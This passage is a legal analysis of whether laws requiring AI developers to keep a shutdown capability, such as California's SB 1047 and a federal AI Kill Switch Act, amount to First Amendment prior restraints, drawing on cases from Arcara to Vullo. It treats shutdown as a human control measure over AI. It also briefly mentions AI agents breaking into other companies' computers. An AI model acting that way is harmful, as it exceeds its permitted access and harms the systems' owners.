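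Even so, parts of the ruling support a shutdown-capability duty. Wachtler accepted that bookshops are not exempt from general laws against nuisances or "hazards to the public health and safety", and that some burdens are too slight to raise a constitutional question. For the latter, he repeated O'Connor's example of a traffic arrest. A duty that leaves the model running looks closer to that arrest than to closing a bookshop for a year. However, the case did not involve preventive equipment, so this is an inference from the court's reasoning.

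New York's ruling matters for SB 1047 because a California statute must satisfy California's own speech clause as well as the First Amendment. California's clause gives every person a right to "freely speak, write and publish" and separately forbids laws that restrain or abridge speech. In the lead opinion in *Golden Gateway Center v. Golden Gateway Tenants Assn* (2001), three of the California Supreme Court's seven justices traced this wording to New York. They explained that many drafters of California's 1849 constitution came from New York, and that the drafters adopted that state's clause almost unchanged and without debate. The justices therefore treated the history of New York's clause as relevant to California's.

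This link gives a challenger only modest help. The history concerns New York's constitutional convention of 1821, whereas Wachtler relied mainly on the state's long tradition of tolerating works that might offend people elsewhere. The California justices also used the history to narrow their clause, concluding that it restrains only the government. A tenants' association therefore had no constitutional right to distribute its newsletter in a private apartment complex.

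A dispute over fruit advertising is a better guide to what California's judges might do. In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court held that making growers pay for generic advertising of their produce did not engage the First Amendment's speech clause. Three years later, the California Supreme Court held that a similar programme did engage the state constitution's speech clause, as it recounted in *Gerawan Farming v. Kawamura*. Under the court's later rulings, as described in *Delano Farms Co. v. Cal. Table Grape Commission*, such a programme receives intermediate scrutiny if the advertising counts as private speech rather than the government's own. As in the bookshop case, only the state court found something to review.

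In *Los Angeles Alliance for Survival v. City of Los Angeles* (2000), the California Supreme Court described the intermediate test for content-neutral rules about the time, place and manner of speech. The rule must be narrowly tailored, serve a significant government interest and leave ample other ways to communicate. The court chose this test over strict scrutiny for a city ordinance on begging, so California's broader speech clause does not always mean a much stricter standard or a different result. In *Edelstein v. San Francisco*, the same court called the state clause "broader and more protective" than its federal counterpart but still upheld a ban on write-in votes in runoff elections. The U.S. Supreme Court had earlier upheld a similar ban in Hawaii.

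A California judge might therefore require the state to justify a shutdown duty even if a federal judge, following Arcara, would not. The state would have a good justification for a duty merely to keep a shutdown switch, since the model could still be used to communicate as before. It would have more to prove if the Attorney General sought an injunction that took a model offline. None of this would affect the AI Kill Switch Act, because a state constitution cannot limit an Act of Congress.

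### Alexander v. United States

Ferris Alexander sold pornography in Minnesota for more than 30 years. Workers at a Minneapolis warehouse wrapped, priced and boxed the goods for some 13 shops, and sales brought in millions of dollars a year. Federal prosecutors indicted Alexander in 1989. After a four-month trial, a jury convicted him of 17 obscenity offences and three offences under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). The RICO convictions depended on the obscenity convictions, which depended on four magazines and three videotapes that several of the shops had sold in multiple copies.

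The judge sentenced Alexander to six years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The same jury then found that he had an interest in 10 commercial properties and 31 current or former businesses, all used in the racketeering. The judge ordered him to forfeit his wholesale and retail businesses, with everything in them, and almost $9 million. The government destroyed the stock, thousands of copies of hundreds of titles, including some that the jury had examined and found not to be obscene.

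Alexander argued that this had the same practical effect as the injunction in Near, because it ended his future lawful sales on account of past unlawful ones. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five justices, replied with a narrower definition from a treatise on free speech, which applied the term "prior restraint" to "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications" before they occur. The classic examples are injunctions and temporary restraining orders, because they "actually forbid speech activities".

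By that definition, Near and Vance were true prior restraints because they involved injunctions against future publications or films. The order against Alexander did not forbid any future speech. Rehnquist wrote that he could return to the adult entertainment business "tomorrow" without risking contempt of court, as long as he had enough money that did not come from racketeering.

Rehnquist found two further differences from the earlier cases. In most of them, officials had held back material that they merely suspected was obscene, whereas RICO takes property because of its financial role in a criminal enterprise, so "books, sports cars, narcotics, and cash are all forfeitable alike". The government had also proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt at a full trial, whereas the prosecutors in Fort Wayne Books had emptied the shops on probable cause. Rehnquist also worried that a contrary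 rule would let racketeers protect their profits by investing them in bookshops. He quoted Arcara's footnote and wrote that its reasoning applied "with equal force".

After finding no prior restraint, the Court upheld the forfeiture under ordinary First Amendment rules. Alexander had weakened his position by conceding that obscenity could lead to prison and heavy fines, and that the government could confiscate a media business that a drug cartel had bought. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the forfeiture was an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment.

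Six justices, including Justice David Souter, agreed that the forfeiture was not a prior restraint. But Souter joined the three dissenters in concluding that the First Amendment forbade the government to take books and films that no court had found obscene, so the Court split five to four on that question.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting with Blackmun and Stevens, called the First Amendment "a rule of substantive protection, not an artifice of categories". He doubted that punishment and prior restraint were so easy to separate. His example was Hugh Singleton, a printer whom an English court sentenced in 1579 to lose his right hand for a tract that had enraged Elizabeth I. Nobody seems to have carried out the sentence, but it would have both punished Singleton and hampered all his later printing. Kennedy also pointed out that the Court had found a prior restraint in Bantam Books even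 though the commission there had placed no legal obstacle in any bookseller's way. He could not see why a warning could be a prior restraint when destroying an entire business was not.

Yet Kennedy did not reject Arcara. He wrote that there is little reason to suspect censorship when the government confiscates a bookshop because of its owner's drug offences. But when the offence is itself speech, he reasoned, the penalty also serves to deter the business of speaking, and there is a real danger that the government means to censor. A developer relying on his dissent would therefore still have to show that the shutdown law was a response to what models say.

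### The switch as a safety device

Under Alexander's definition, a shutdown-capability duty is not a prior restraint. A developer that installs a shutdown switch may train its model to discuss any subject and take any position, and no official has to approve the result. The Supreme Court explained in a footnote that the doctrine arose in response to English licensing of printers and presses, and that Near extended it to judges' injunctions against future speech. SB 1047's shutdown-capability duty was neither a licensing scheme nor an injunction.

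The government can also use the definition to answer Bantam Books, the best precedent for treating a threat alone as a restraint. Rehnquist grouped that case with others in which officials had acted against particular materials they suspected were obscene. By contrast, a legislature that requires a shutdown switch on every model above a certain size has not judged any model's output.

The duty then resembles a safety rule requiring factory machines to have an emergency stop button that cuts the power at once. Such a rule applies before anyone has been injured and regardless of what the machine makes. Nobody would call it a ban on production, although someone may one day use the button to halt production. Wachtler's remark that bookshops must obey general health and safety laws is probably the closest judicial support for this comparison, although he was discussing the closure of a building.

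The comparison also helps with the hypothetical law that requires newspapers to fit their presses with a stopping device. Industrial printing presses already have emergency stops so that workers can halt the rollers if a sleeve gets caught. A workplace rule requiring these stops on all machines with rollers would raise no serious First Amendment problem, even though newspapers would have to comply. The hypothetical law is alarming because it applies only to newspapers and has no evident purpose except to let someone stop the news. Whether a law requiring the same equipment is constitutional could therefore depend on whom it covers and why.

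An AI shutdown law falls between those two. It is narrower than a rule for all machinery, and most of the systems it covers produce text. Opponents could compare it to the ink-and-paper tax and argue that it inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. The government would reply that SB 1047 defined covered models by computing power and cost. A model that controlled robots or predicted the weather would have been covered if its training was large enough, and a small model would have been exempt even if it wrote only political essays. The federal bill is somewhat more vulnerable because it covers only commercial systems with large revenues, many of which are likely to be general-purpose chatbots.

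The government has a second, separate reply. In the ink-and-paper case, the Court left room for treating the press differently if one of its special characteristics justified doing so, but Minnesota could not point to one. Large AI models do have a relevant characteristic, because they can act as well as write. Agents built on them have broken into other companies' computers. If a court still found that the law singled out expression, the duty would lose Arcara's complete exemption from First Amendment review, but that finding alone would not make it a prior restraint.

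### Developers who have done nothing wrong

Both bookshop cases concerned the consequences of unlawful activity. Alexander lost his shops after a jury convicted him, and a New York court could close a building only after finding that it was a nuisance. Rehnquist's argument rested on the distinction between prior restraints and punishments for past conduct. A capability duty does not punish past conduct, and SB 1047 would have imposed one before training began, even on developers who had broken no law. An opponent could argue that such a duty looks forward, as a prior restraint does, and that the Alexander decision therefore does not support it.

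The best reply is that proof of wrongdoing matters for penalties, not for safety standards. Cities require fire exits even in theatres that have never had a fire. The trial in Alexander mattered because the government was about to take someone's property and destroy lawful books. A duty to install equipment does neither, so a trial matters less. An order is also a prior restraint only if it forbids communication, and a rule that forbids none does not become one by applying before anyone has done wrong. In Arcara, the owner of the bookshop was not accused of any crime, and the Court still allowed an order far harsher than a duty to keep a shutdown switch.

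This reply works better for the capability duty than for an order to use the switch. If an official shut down a model because of something it might do, without a court finding, the government could no longer rely on Alexander, where a trial came first. Its position would be closer to that of the prosecutors in Fort Wayne Books, who acted before proving their case.

### No shop down the street

The footnote in Arcara relied on the bookseller's freedom to trade elsewhere, and Rehnquist likewise stressed that Alexander could open new shops. A developer may have no comparable option. The closure in Arcara applied only to a building, whereas a full shutdown as SB 1047 defined it would have applied to the model itself, so moving the model to another data centre would have achieved nothing. Kennedy made the related point that nobody could buy Alexander's stock at another address because the government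 had destroyed it. Users who had built their work around one model's abilities might not find them in another.

The government can respond that the Court did not insist on a convenient substitute, since it wrote that the bookseller was free to move "even if such locations are difficult to find". The developer could still publish anything the model had already written, run its other models, or release a corrected version. Unlike Alexander, who could not get his films back, the developer could also restart the same model once the danger had passed, because a shutdown leaves the model weights intact unless a court separately orders their deletion.

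These answers are persuasive for a short shutdown, but they weaken the longer it lasts. The closure in Arcara would have lasted one year, and Kennedy distinguished it from permanent destruction because it was temporary. Under an order with no end date, the developer would still have the weights but could not lawfully run them. Rehnquist emphasised the freedom to start again, but if the order also covered any corrected version, the developer could do so only with a different model, which might cost another $100 million to train.

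## Whether running an AI model counts as speech, and whose

Courts have not settled whether shutting down a model stops speech that the First Amendment protects, though both sides of the argument so far have assumed that it does. Four things about a model might count as speech: the source code that programmers write, the weights that training produces, the developer's choices about how the model should behave, and the outputs. A shutdown affects some of these far more than others. Users may also have a right to receive what a model produces, even if nobody has a right to say it.

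### Source code

If source code is speech, the speakers are the programmers who write it. The main precedent began with a dispute over Snuffle, an encryption method that Daniel Bernstein devised as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, two programs in C, and English instructions that restated the programs. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of these materials. Bernstein sued in 1995. The Commerce Department later took over the licensing, and its rules could treat posting encryption software on the internet as exporting it.

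In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. If an application went to the President, the rules set no deadline, and no court could review the result. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a computer. The majority rejected the idea that "even one drop" of such functionality removes all protection.

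The judges also refused to excuse the rules just because Bernstein could explain Snuffle in some other way. They pointed out that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations or graphs, but that this would not let the government review economists' equations before publication. A developer could cite this passage against the argument that users of a stopped model can switch to another.

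In another passage, which helps the government, the judges distinguished the encryption rules from general laws such as building permit requirements. An official could spitefully refuse a newspaper a permit for a new printing plant, but such opportunities arise too rarely for permit laws to work well as censorship. A shutdown duty that depends on computing power looks more like a building law. The emergency orders in the AI Kill Switch Act look more like the encryption licences, because an official would judge models one at a time.

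Less than five months after issuing the opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, order of September 30, 1999). The government then loosened its rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court in April 2000. In 2003 the trial judge, who had earlier ruled for Bernstein, held that Bernstein lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. No court has to follow the 1999 opinion, though judges may still find its reasoning persuasive.

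Two other appeals courts also treated code as speech but gave more weight to what it does. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but still upheld an injunction that stopped a hacker magazine's publisher from posting it. The court considered the ban content-neutral because it was aimed at what the program could do.

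A shutdown hardly restricts programmers' speech, because they can still publish the model's source code, teach it and discuss it at conferences while the model is off.

### Model weights

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write and discuss, and which resemble material from graduate courses. The claim that weights are speech is weaker, because no person writes them or discusses trillions of them one by one, and they instruct a machine rather than convey ideas to a person. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program that a computer produces from the source code.

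Mark and Scher also compare a model to a skyscraper. The design of the lift shafts and foundations is functional, while other parts of the architecture are expressive, and the First Amendment does not protect the functional parts merely because the same plans show both. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce expression, so function and expression may be impossible to separate.

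The case law supports them less than they suggest. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in Bernstein, but the panel said it expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected. The panel's reasoning still favours their conclusion, because the panel stressed that programmers write source code for other people to read.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, had made a similar distinction a year earlier in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argued that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as machine-readable instructions. The word "general" in the title leaves room for exceptions, such as when a researcher publishes a small model's weights to demonstrate a finding. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that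 hardly anyone can read weights. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

An opponent could reply that nobody can read the grooves of a vinyl record either, yet banning the record would suppress the music. This is a good reply, but it treats the weights as valuable for what they produce, so it depends on whether the First Amendment protects the outputs. A shutdown also leaves the weights on the developer's computers and only prevents the developer from running them. A shutdown duty might impose a separate burden by discouraging developers from publishing weights they could not recall.

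### The developer's design choices

Developers decide what data to train a model on, which answers to reward and which requests it should refuse. If these decisions are expressive, the developer is a speaker, much like a newspaper editor. Supporters of this view rely on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court explained that social media companies engage in expression when they select and remove posts under their own content rules. Paradis (2024) argued that Moody made the First Amendment a serious problem for laws on large language models.

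The fullest version of the argument appears in a brief by outside groups in Anthropic v. Department of War, a case before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, filed it on June 17 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other groups. The case began after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other customers. Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction for Anthropic in March. The case does not concern the Commerce Department directive that took two Anthropic models offline in June.

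The groups argued in their brief that people at Anthropic had shaped what Claude says. Employees chose its training data and trained it to judge its own answers against a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution. They also trained it to always refuse some requests, such as those for child exploitation material. The groups concluded that the government cannot make a company remove such safeguards, just as it cannot make a newspaper print an article. They cited NetChoice v. Bonta, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about algorithms that follow "human editorial directions".

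This argument fits the Pentagon's demand better than a shutdown duty. The groups objected mainly to the government forcing Anthropic to change what Claude would do and punishing the company for refusing. A duty to keep a shutdown switch requires no change to a model's answers or refusals. A shutdown order would take more from the developer, because none of its choices would have any effect once the model stopped. The government could still answer, as in Arcara, that its reasons were unrelated to those choices. That answer would be less convincing if officials had attacked the developer's views. According to FIRE and the other groups, the Secretary of War had criticised Anthropic's "ideological whims", and such remarks could help a developer show the kind of pretext Justice O'Connor warned about.

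The Court did not decide in Moody whether a feed is expressive if its algorithm responds only to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted that a company is still expressing itself when it leaves decisions to an AI. Joel Thayer relies on both points in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports child-safety rules for chatbots. Thayer suggests that AI systems may receive weaker protection because they mainly respond to users' prompts. But a model that refuses a request because its developer trained it to refuse is not responding only to the user. The developer's First Amendment claim seems strongest for such refusals and for answers that follow its written principles. It is much weaker for an answer that nobody at the company foresaw, such as one about plumbing.

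### The outputs

Outputs matter most to the constitutional question because a shutdown stops a model from producing more of them. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argued that outputs are nobody's protected speech. Salib is a law professor in Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He believes effective safety laws will have to limit what models can output, and that the best of those laws would struggle to survive the strictest constitutional tests.

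Salib rules out each possible speaker. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer does not write the model's weights, cannot reliably predict its answers, and wants a system that can produce almost any statement, including ones that nobody at the company believes. If someone asks a model for its favourite number, for example, most of the possible answers would not be the programmer's own. The user is not the speaker either, because people ask a model questions to get something other than their own thoughts. Salib compares the developer to a parent whose child is talking, and the user to someone talking with another person. A company's speech rights derive from those of its people, so the company has no claim if none of them is speaking.

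Other scholars reach the same conclusion for different reasons. According to Lawfare, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that output is not speech unless a human speaker knows its content as the model generates it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that the most advanced models do not intend to communicate.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, leaned toward protecting outputs, though they thought the developer's own claim might be hard to decide. They compared an AI company that selects data and corrects answers to a publisher that hires reporters and sets procedures for them, but admitted that this might prove too much, since almost any business decision can affect what a company says. They also considered law professor Dan Burk's comparison of AI output to patterns in clouds, in which people find meaning that nobody put there. They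 thought this went too far the other way, because developers design models to produce text that people understand.

Volokh and colleagues had more confidence in the rights of users, who often speak with a model's help when they draft or edit text. Federal appeals courts have protected people who film police officers in public, even though a camera isn't a speaker, because a recording helps them tell others what happened. Volokh and colleagues would protect the use of AI as a tool for the same reason. Mark and Scher largely agree. They accept that a user controls a model less closely than a painter controls a brush, but they doubt that a court would deny protection just because the result surprised the user.

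In a discussion that FIRE published, one speaker treated an AI model as a tool of the company that runs it, like Benjamin Franklin's press. Freedom of the press means that Franklin is free to operate his press, even though the press itself has no rights. By this reasoning, running a model would be protected activity, which an opponent of a shutdown needs to show. Salib's objection still applies, because Franklin knew what he was printing.

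Mwafulirwa (2026) takes a middle position in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, arguing that protection depends on how closely the output is connected to people. Courts would look at evidence such as how much of the training data people created, whether prompts shape the results and whether the system operates without human instruction. Mwafulirwa thinks current chatbots still have the necessary connection, but an agent that works for days on a brief instruction might not.

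Mark and Scher point out that people read some of a model's text, while agent software turns some of it into actions such as web searches. A command that deletes a file does not communicate an idea to anyone. A shutdown stops such commands along with essays and legal research, so a court may find both conduct and speech in the same running model. A court that followed Corley could ask whether the government was trying to stop the conduct or the speech.

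In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, left open whether an AI model's output is speech. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself after months of using Character.AI, an app on which chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for negligence and wrongful death. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing partly that a ruling for Garcia would infringe its users' First Amendment rights. Conway let the case go ahead. According to Thayer, she drew on Barrett's opinion in Moody and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

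In the ruling, Conway complained that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argued that the ruling went against both law and logic, while Meetali Jain, whose organisation brought the case, told the Columbia Journalism Review that words and speech are different and that only speech deserves protection.

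Conway's order gives Salib only modest support. At an early stage of the case, she declined to find that the output was speech, but she did not rule that it wasn't, and other courts do not have to follow her. Garcia sought compensation for past harm, so the case did not involve a prior restraint. According to the brief by FIRE and its allies, a federal court in California applied First Amendment scrutiny to an AI company's claims in X.AI v. Bonta in March 2026. That does not establish that outputs are speech, because a company can have speech rights of its own even if its model's answers are not speech.

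### Users' right to receive information

Users may have a claim even if Salib is right that nobody is speaking. Volokh and colleagues consider this the strongest argument for protecting AI output. Their best precedent is Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court found that the law burdened the addressees' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign government that sent the material had any. Volokh and colleagues add that readers have a protected interest in the works of Aristotle and Machiavelli, even though the dead have no constitutional rights.

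Critics doubt that these cases extend to machines. The legal scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik would limit the right to communications that people create. Mark and Scher find the argument from listeners' rights compelling, but they warn that a sound, such as a tree falling, does not become speech just because someone hears it. Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, pointed to Bluman v. FEC, in which the courts upheld a ban on certain foreigners' spending in American elections, even though voters might have wanted to hear their messages. Volokh and colleagues reply that Bluman reflects special rules about foreigners taking part in government, and that Lamont remains good law.

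Volokh and his co-authors also cite Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), which shows that the government can sometimes prevail even when a right to listen exists. American scholars wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not let into the country. The Court acknowledged their right to receive ideas but upheld the government's decision because officials had given a legitimate reason for it. Immigration law gives officials unusual freedom, so a court might demand more from an agency that shut down a model.

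Salib's disagreement with Volokh and his co-authors is narrower than the titles of their articles suggest. Salib accepts that the First Amendment protects people's interest in listening to AI and in using it as a tool for their own speech, but he thinks laws affecting those interests burden protected speech only indirectly and should face a lighter test. Volokh and his co-authors would generally give AI output the same protection as other speech.

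Salib compares AI to other tools for speech, such as theatres and radio waves, but that comparison does not always help the government. In Southeastern Promotions, the Court found a prior restraint when a city kept *Hair* out of its theatre, because officials had judged the show's content. If an agency cut off a model because it disliked the model's answers, calling the model a tool would probably not save the order. The comparison helps the government more when a rule is based on computing power, which does not depend on what anyone wants to read. Lamont also concerned a law that singled out particular ideas, whereas a full shutdown cuts off information on every subject.

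### Who could bring a challenge

If the First Amendment protects neither the model's outputs nor anyone's interest in making or receiving them, the prior restraint objection fails, because a shutdown would restrain no protected speech. Protection for source code or weights alone would not change this, since a shutdown leaves both intact. A developer could still argue that an agency had exceeded its powers or denied it a fair hearing.

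If only users have protected interests, the challenge has to rest on their rights. Users brought the WeChat case, and an Anthropic customer has sued over the directive of June 2026. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court made such suits harder by requiring listeners to have a concrete and specific connection to the speaker. Someone who uses a particular model every day could probably show that connection if a court treated the model as the speaker. Developers may also be able to assert their users' rights. Character Technologies tried to do this, and Judge Conway appears to have allowed it even though she would not say that the output was speech.

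If users challenged a law that only required developers to keep a shutdown switch, a court might tell them to wait until someone ordered a shutdown, because they lose nothing while the model keeps running. A developer could sue sooner, because it would have to build the switch and could face penalties if it didn't. But to win on prior restraint, it would still need to show that the requirement restricted speech, either its own or its users'.

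## Keeping the ability to shut down, including for published weights

A developer that challenges a duty to keep a shutdown switch must identify speech that the duty stops. The simplest defence of the duty is that it stops none, because a model with a switch can answer every question that a model without one can. The duty would then fall outside Alexander's definition of a prior restraint. On this view, the duty restrains nothing until someone uses the switch, and a court should then examine the law or order that led to its use.

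This defence works well for section 22603(a)(2) of SB 1047, which required only the ability to shut a model down. But the bill also bound developers to the shutdown conditions they had written, barred them from offering dangerous models to the public, and required cloud companies to be able to cut off their customers. A developer might therefore have had to take a model offline without an order from any official.

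### Conditions that developers write themselves

The California Legislature required developers to follow their own shutdown conditions, and required each protocol to state that compliance was a condition of training, operating or possessing the model. The wording had to be specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. A developer that named theft of the weights as a condition for shutdown, then kept its model running after a theft, would have broken its own terms for operating the model. The yearly outside audit would probably have caught this.

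The state would then be enforcing a shutdown for a reason the developer had chosen. Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991) involved a similar self-imposed restriction. Two Minnesota newspapers had promised a source confidentiality and then named him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from his claim for damages, partly because they had imposed the restriction on themselves. A developer could likewise promise to shut down its model after an event unrelated to what the model says, such as a theft or a loss of control.

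The comparison is imperfect because the newspapers didn't have to promise anything, while a developer under SB 1047 would have had to write some conditions. Weak conditions would have carried a legal risk. If the Attorney General accused the developer of failing to take reasonable care, the court would have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of developers with comparable models, so a cautious company might have copied its strictest competitor.

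Even so, the developer would have kept a good deal of control. Its protocol had to explain how the protocol itself could be modified, and the developer had 30 days after a material change to publish a new redacted copy. The text did not stop the developer from relaxing a shutdown condition, though doing so during an incident would have looked bad in court. Because the developer could rewrite the rule that bound it, that rule is hard to call a prior restraint.

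### Dangerous models already in use

Section 22603(c), the ban on offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, gave developers less choice. Earlier drafts had told them to "refrain from initiating" commercial, public or widespread use of such a model, which suggests a decision made once, at launch. According to a June 2024 analysis for a California Legislature committee, the problem with "refrain" was that it might only require a developer to try its best. The committee replaced this wording with a flat ban on using the model commercially or publicly, or making it available for such use.

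Using a model and making it available both continue after launch. If a developer had released a model in January and discovered in March that it posed an unreasonable risk, the final wording would probably have required the developer to withdraw it. This reading rests on the wording alone, because the committee did not say that it intended this result. Withdrawal would not have been a full shutdown, since the developer could have kept running the model for training and evaluation.

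This duty could have restricted speech, if a model's outputs are speech. The bill's definition of critical harm included cyberattacks for which a model provided "precise instructions", so the reason for withdrawing a model might have been the content of its outputs. But the procedure would have differed from the one in Near. The developer would have judged the risk first. If it kept the model available and the Attorney General sued for a penalty, a court would have decided afterwards whether the risk had been unreasonable. A restraint of the kind in Near would have begun only if the Attorney General obtained an injunction. The June draft listed a court-ordered full shutdown and deletion of the weights among the remedies, while the final bill referred only to injunctions and other appropriate relief.

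The ban also did not depend on the switch. A developer without a switch would still have had to withdraw a dangerous model, though doing so would have been harder. If a court had struck down the ban as a restriction on speech, the duty to have a switch could have survived as an equipment requirement, but no one would have been legally required to use the switch.

### Cloud companies with a switch

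SB 1047's duty on cloud companies raises a different problem, because a company that rents out computers has little reason to defend what its customers' models produce. An earlier draft required these companies to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The June amendments deleted those words, and the final bill required the capability without saying when a company should use it. The bill neither required cloud companies to write their own shutdown conditions nor gave customers a right to notice or a hearing before losing service.

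The companies would also have had to record each large customer's identity, means of payment and internet addresses, keep records of their own actions for seven years, and show the records to the Attorney General on request. A state official who wanted a model offline could therefore have found out whose computers it ran on. The distributor in Bantam Books gave in to official pressure over books it had not written or published, and a cloud company might give in just as easily.

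Yet the duty would have added little to the power these companies already have. Whoever owns a computer can turn it off, and a cloud company can normally cut off a customer that does not pay. SB 1047 would mainly have made this faster and better planned. If a company cut off a model on its own, the customer would have a contract dispute, not a First Amendment claim. The constitutional danger is that an official could persuade the company to do it, and that danger is the same when the developer controls the shutdown.

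### Pressure without an order

An official who wants a model offline may be able to persuade the developer by phone, without a legal order. A developer without a working shutdown switch could answer that a safe shutdown would take weeks, but one legally required to keep a switch ready could not use that excuse.

The Supreme Court dealt with this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, was investigating policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. One of them, Carry Guard, unlawfully covered gun owners for intentional crimes. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in February 2018 and told them her department would be less interested in violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed, and later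 accepted a $5 million fine for its NRA policies.

Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed the NRA's account was true, and all nine justices held that on those facts Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use the power of her office to make a business punish or suppress the group's speech. It did not matter that some of the insurance was illegal, or that Vullo had offered leniency rather than threatened a penalty. The Court did not decide whether Vullo was immune from paying damages.

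The U.S. Supreme Court also observed that people feel less free to ignore an official whose authority is greater and more direct. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, and would decide every year which companies the law covered. Companies would therefore find even a polite request from the Secretary hard to refuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Vullo and the Dangers of Government Coercion Over Speech* drew a similar lesson from the case, warning that officials can use even valid regulatory powers to coerce private companies.

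The best reply is that the Court condemned an abuse of regulatory power but still let New York license, investigate and fine insurers. By the same reasoning, a developer should sue an official who misuses a shutdown switch rather than challenge the law that requires the switch. The government can add that a company running a hosted model can already disconnect it. When the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the federal bill, it complained that the Commerce Department had needed to "awkwardly use an export law" against two Anthropic models. Anthropic took them offline even though no law required it to keep a switch.

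This reply is convincing for a full shutdown, which millions of users would notice and journalists would ask about. It is weaker for the federal bill's requirement that companies be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, because a quiet suspension might never become public. The NRA had official letters, a press release and signed settlements to point to, but a phone call about one user may leave no record. The rule in Vullo is also limited to pressure meant to punish or suppress speech. An official who pressed a developer to pause its model because of a sincere fear of a cyberattack would not violate that rule, even if the fear was exaggerated.

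### Wiretaps and encryption

Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has imposed a comparable duty on phone companies, requiring them to build their networks so that police with legal authority can tap calls. It gives the police no new power to listen, because that power comes from separate statutes passed in 1968 and 1978. CALEA therefore separates the capability from the power to use it, as a defender of SB 1047 would.

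That history gives the government limited help, because a law can stand for decades without a court ruling on a particular objection to it. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), universities and others objected when the commission extended CALEA to broadband and internet phone services. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the extension by two votes to one. The dispute was about what Congress meant by "telecommunications carrier" and "information services". Nobody asked the judges to treat the wiretap capability as a restriction on speech, and they did not.

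One part of the ruling would still help a government defending a shutdown switch. The challengers feared that the commission would later apply CALEA throughout private networks, such as those on university campuses. The D.C. Circuit refused to consider this because "unfounded fears" about a future extension give a court nothing to decide. A court could likewise refuse to consider a developer's objection if it were only that a later official might abuse the switch, though the developer could still challenge the duty to build one.

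Opponents can reply that a wiretap lets the conversation continue, while a shutdown ends it. A wiretap can still discourage speech. The ACLU argued that extending CALEA to online communications would chill First Amendment rights, because people sometimes need to communicate privately and anonymously. But a person who knows the police might be listening can still choose to speak, a choice that the user of a model that has been shut down doesn't have.

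CALEA also exempts "information services", which include electronic publishing and any service for "generating" or retrieving information over a telecommunications network. A hosted chatbot would seem to fit that definition. The exemption was a policy choice by Congress and does not prove that the Constitution required it. Still, a government that cites CALEA as a template would have to explain why it wants to impose a capability duty where Congress declined to.

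The clearest argument that a duty to keep a capability can itself be a prior restraint comes from a dispute over encryption. In *Deep Dive into Crypto “Exceptional Access” Mandates*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Cardozo and Crocker (2015) considered proposals to make companies keep a way for police to read encrypted messages. They argued that such a law would put the government in control of how people develop encryption software. Since that software is speech, they reasoned, a programmer who could not lawfully release a version without police access would face a prior restraint.

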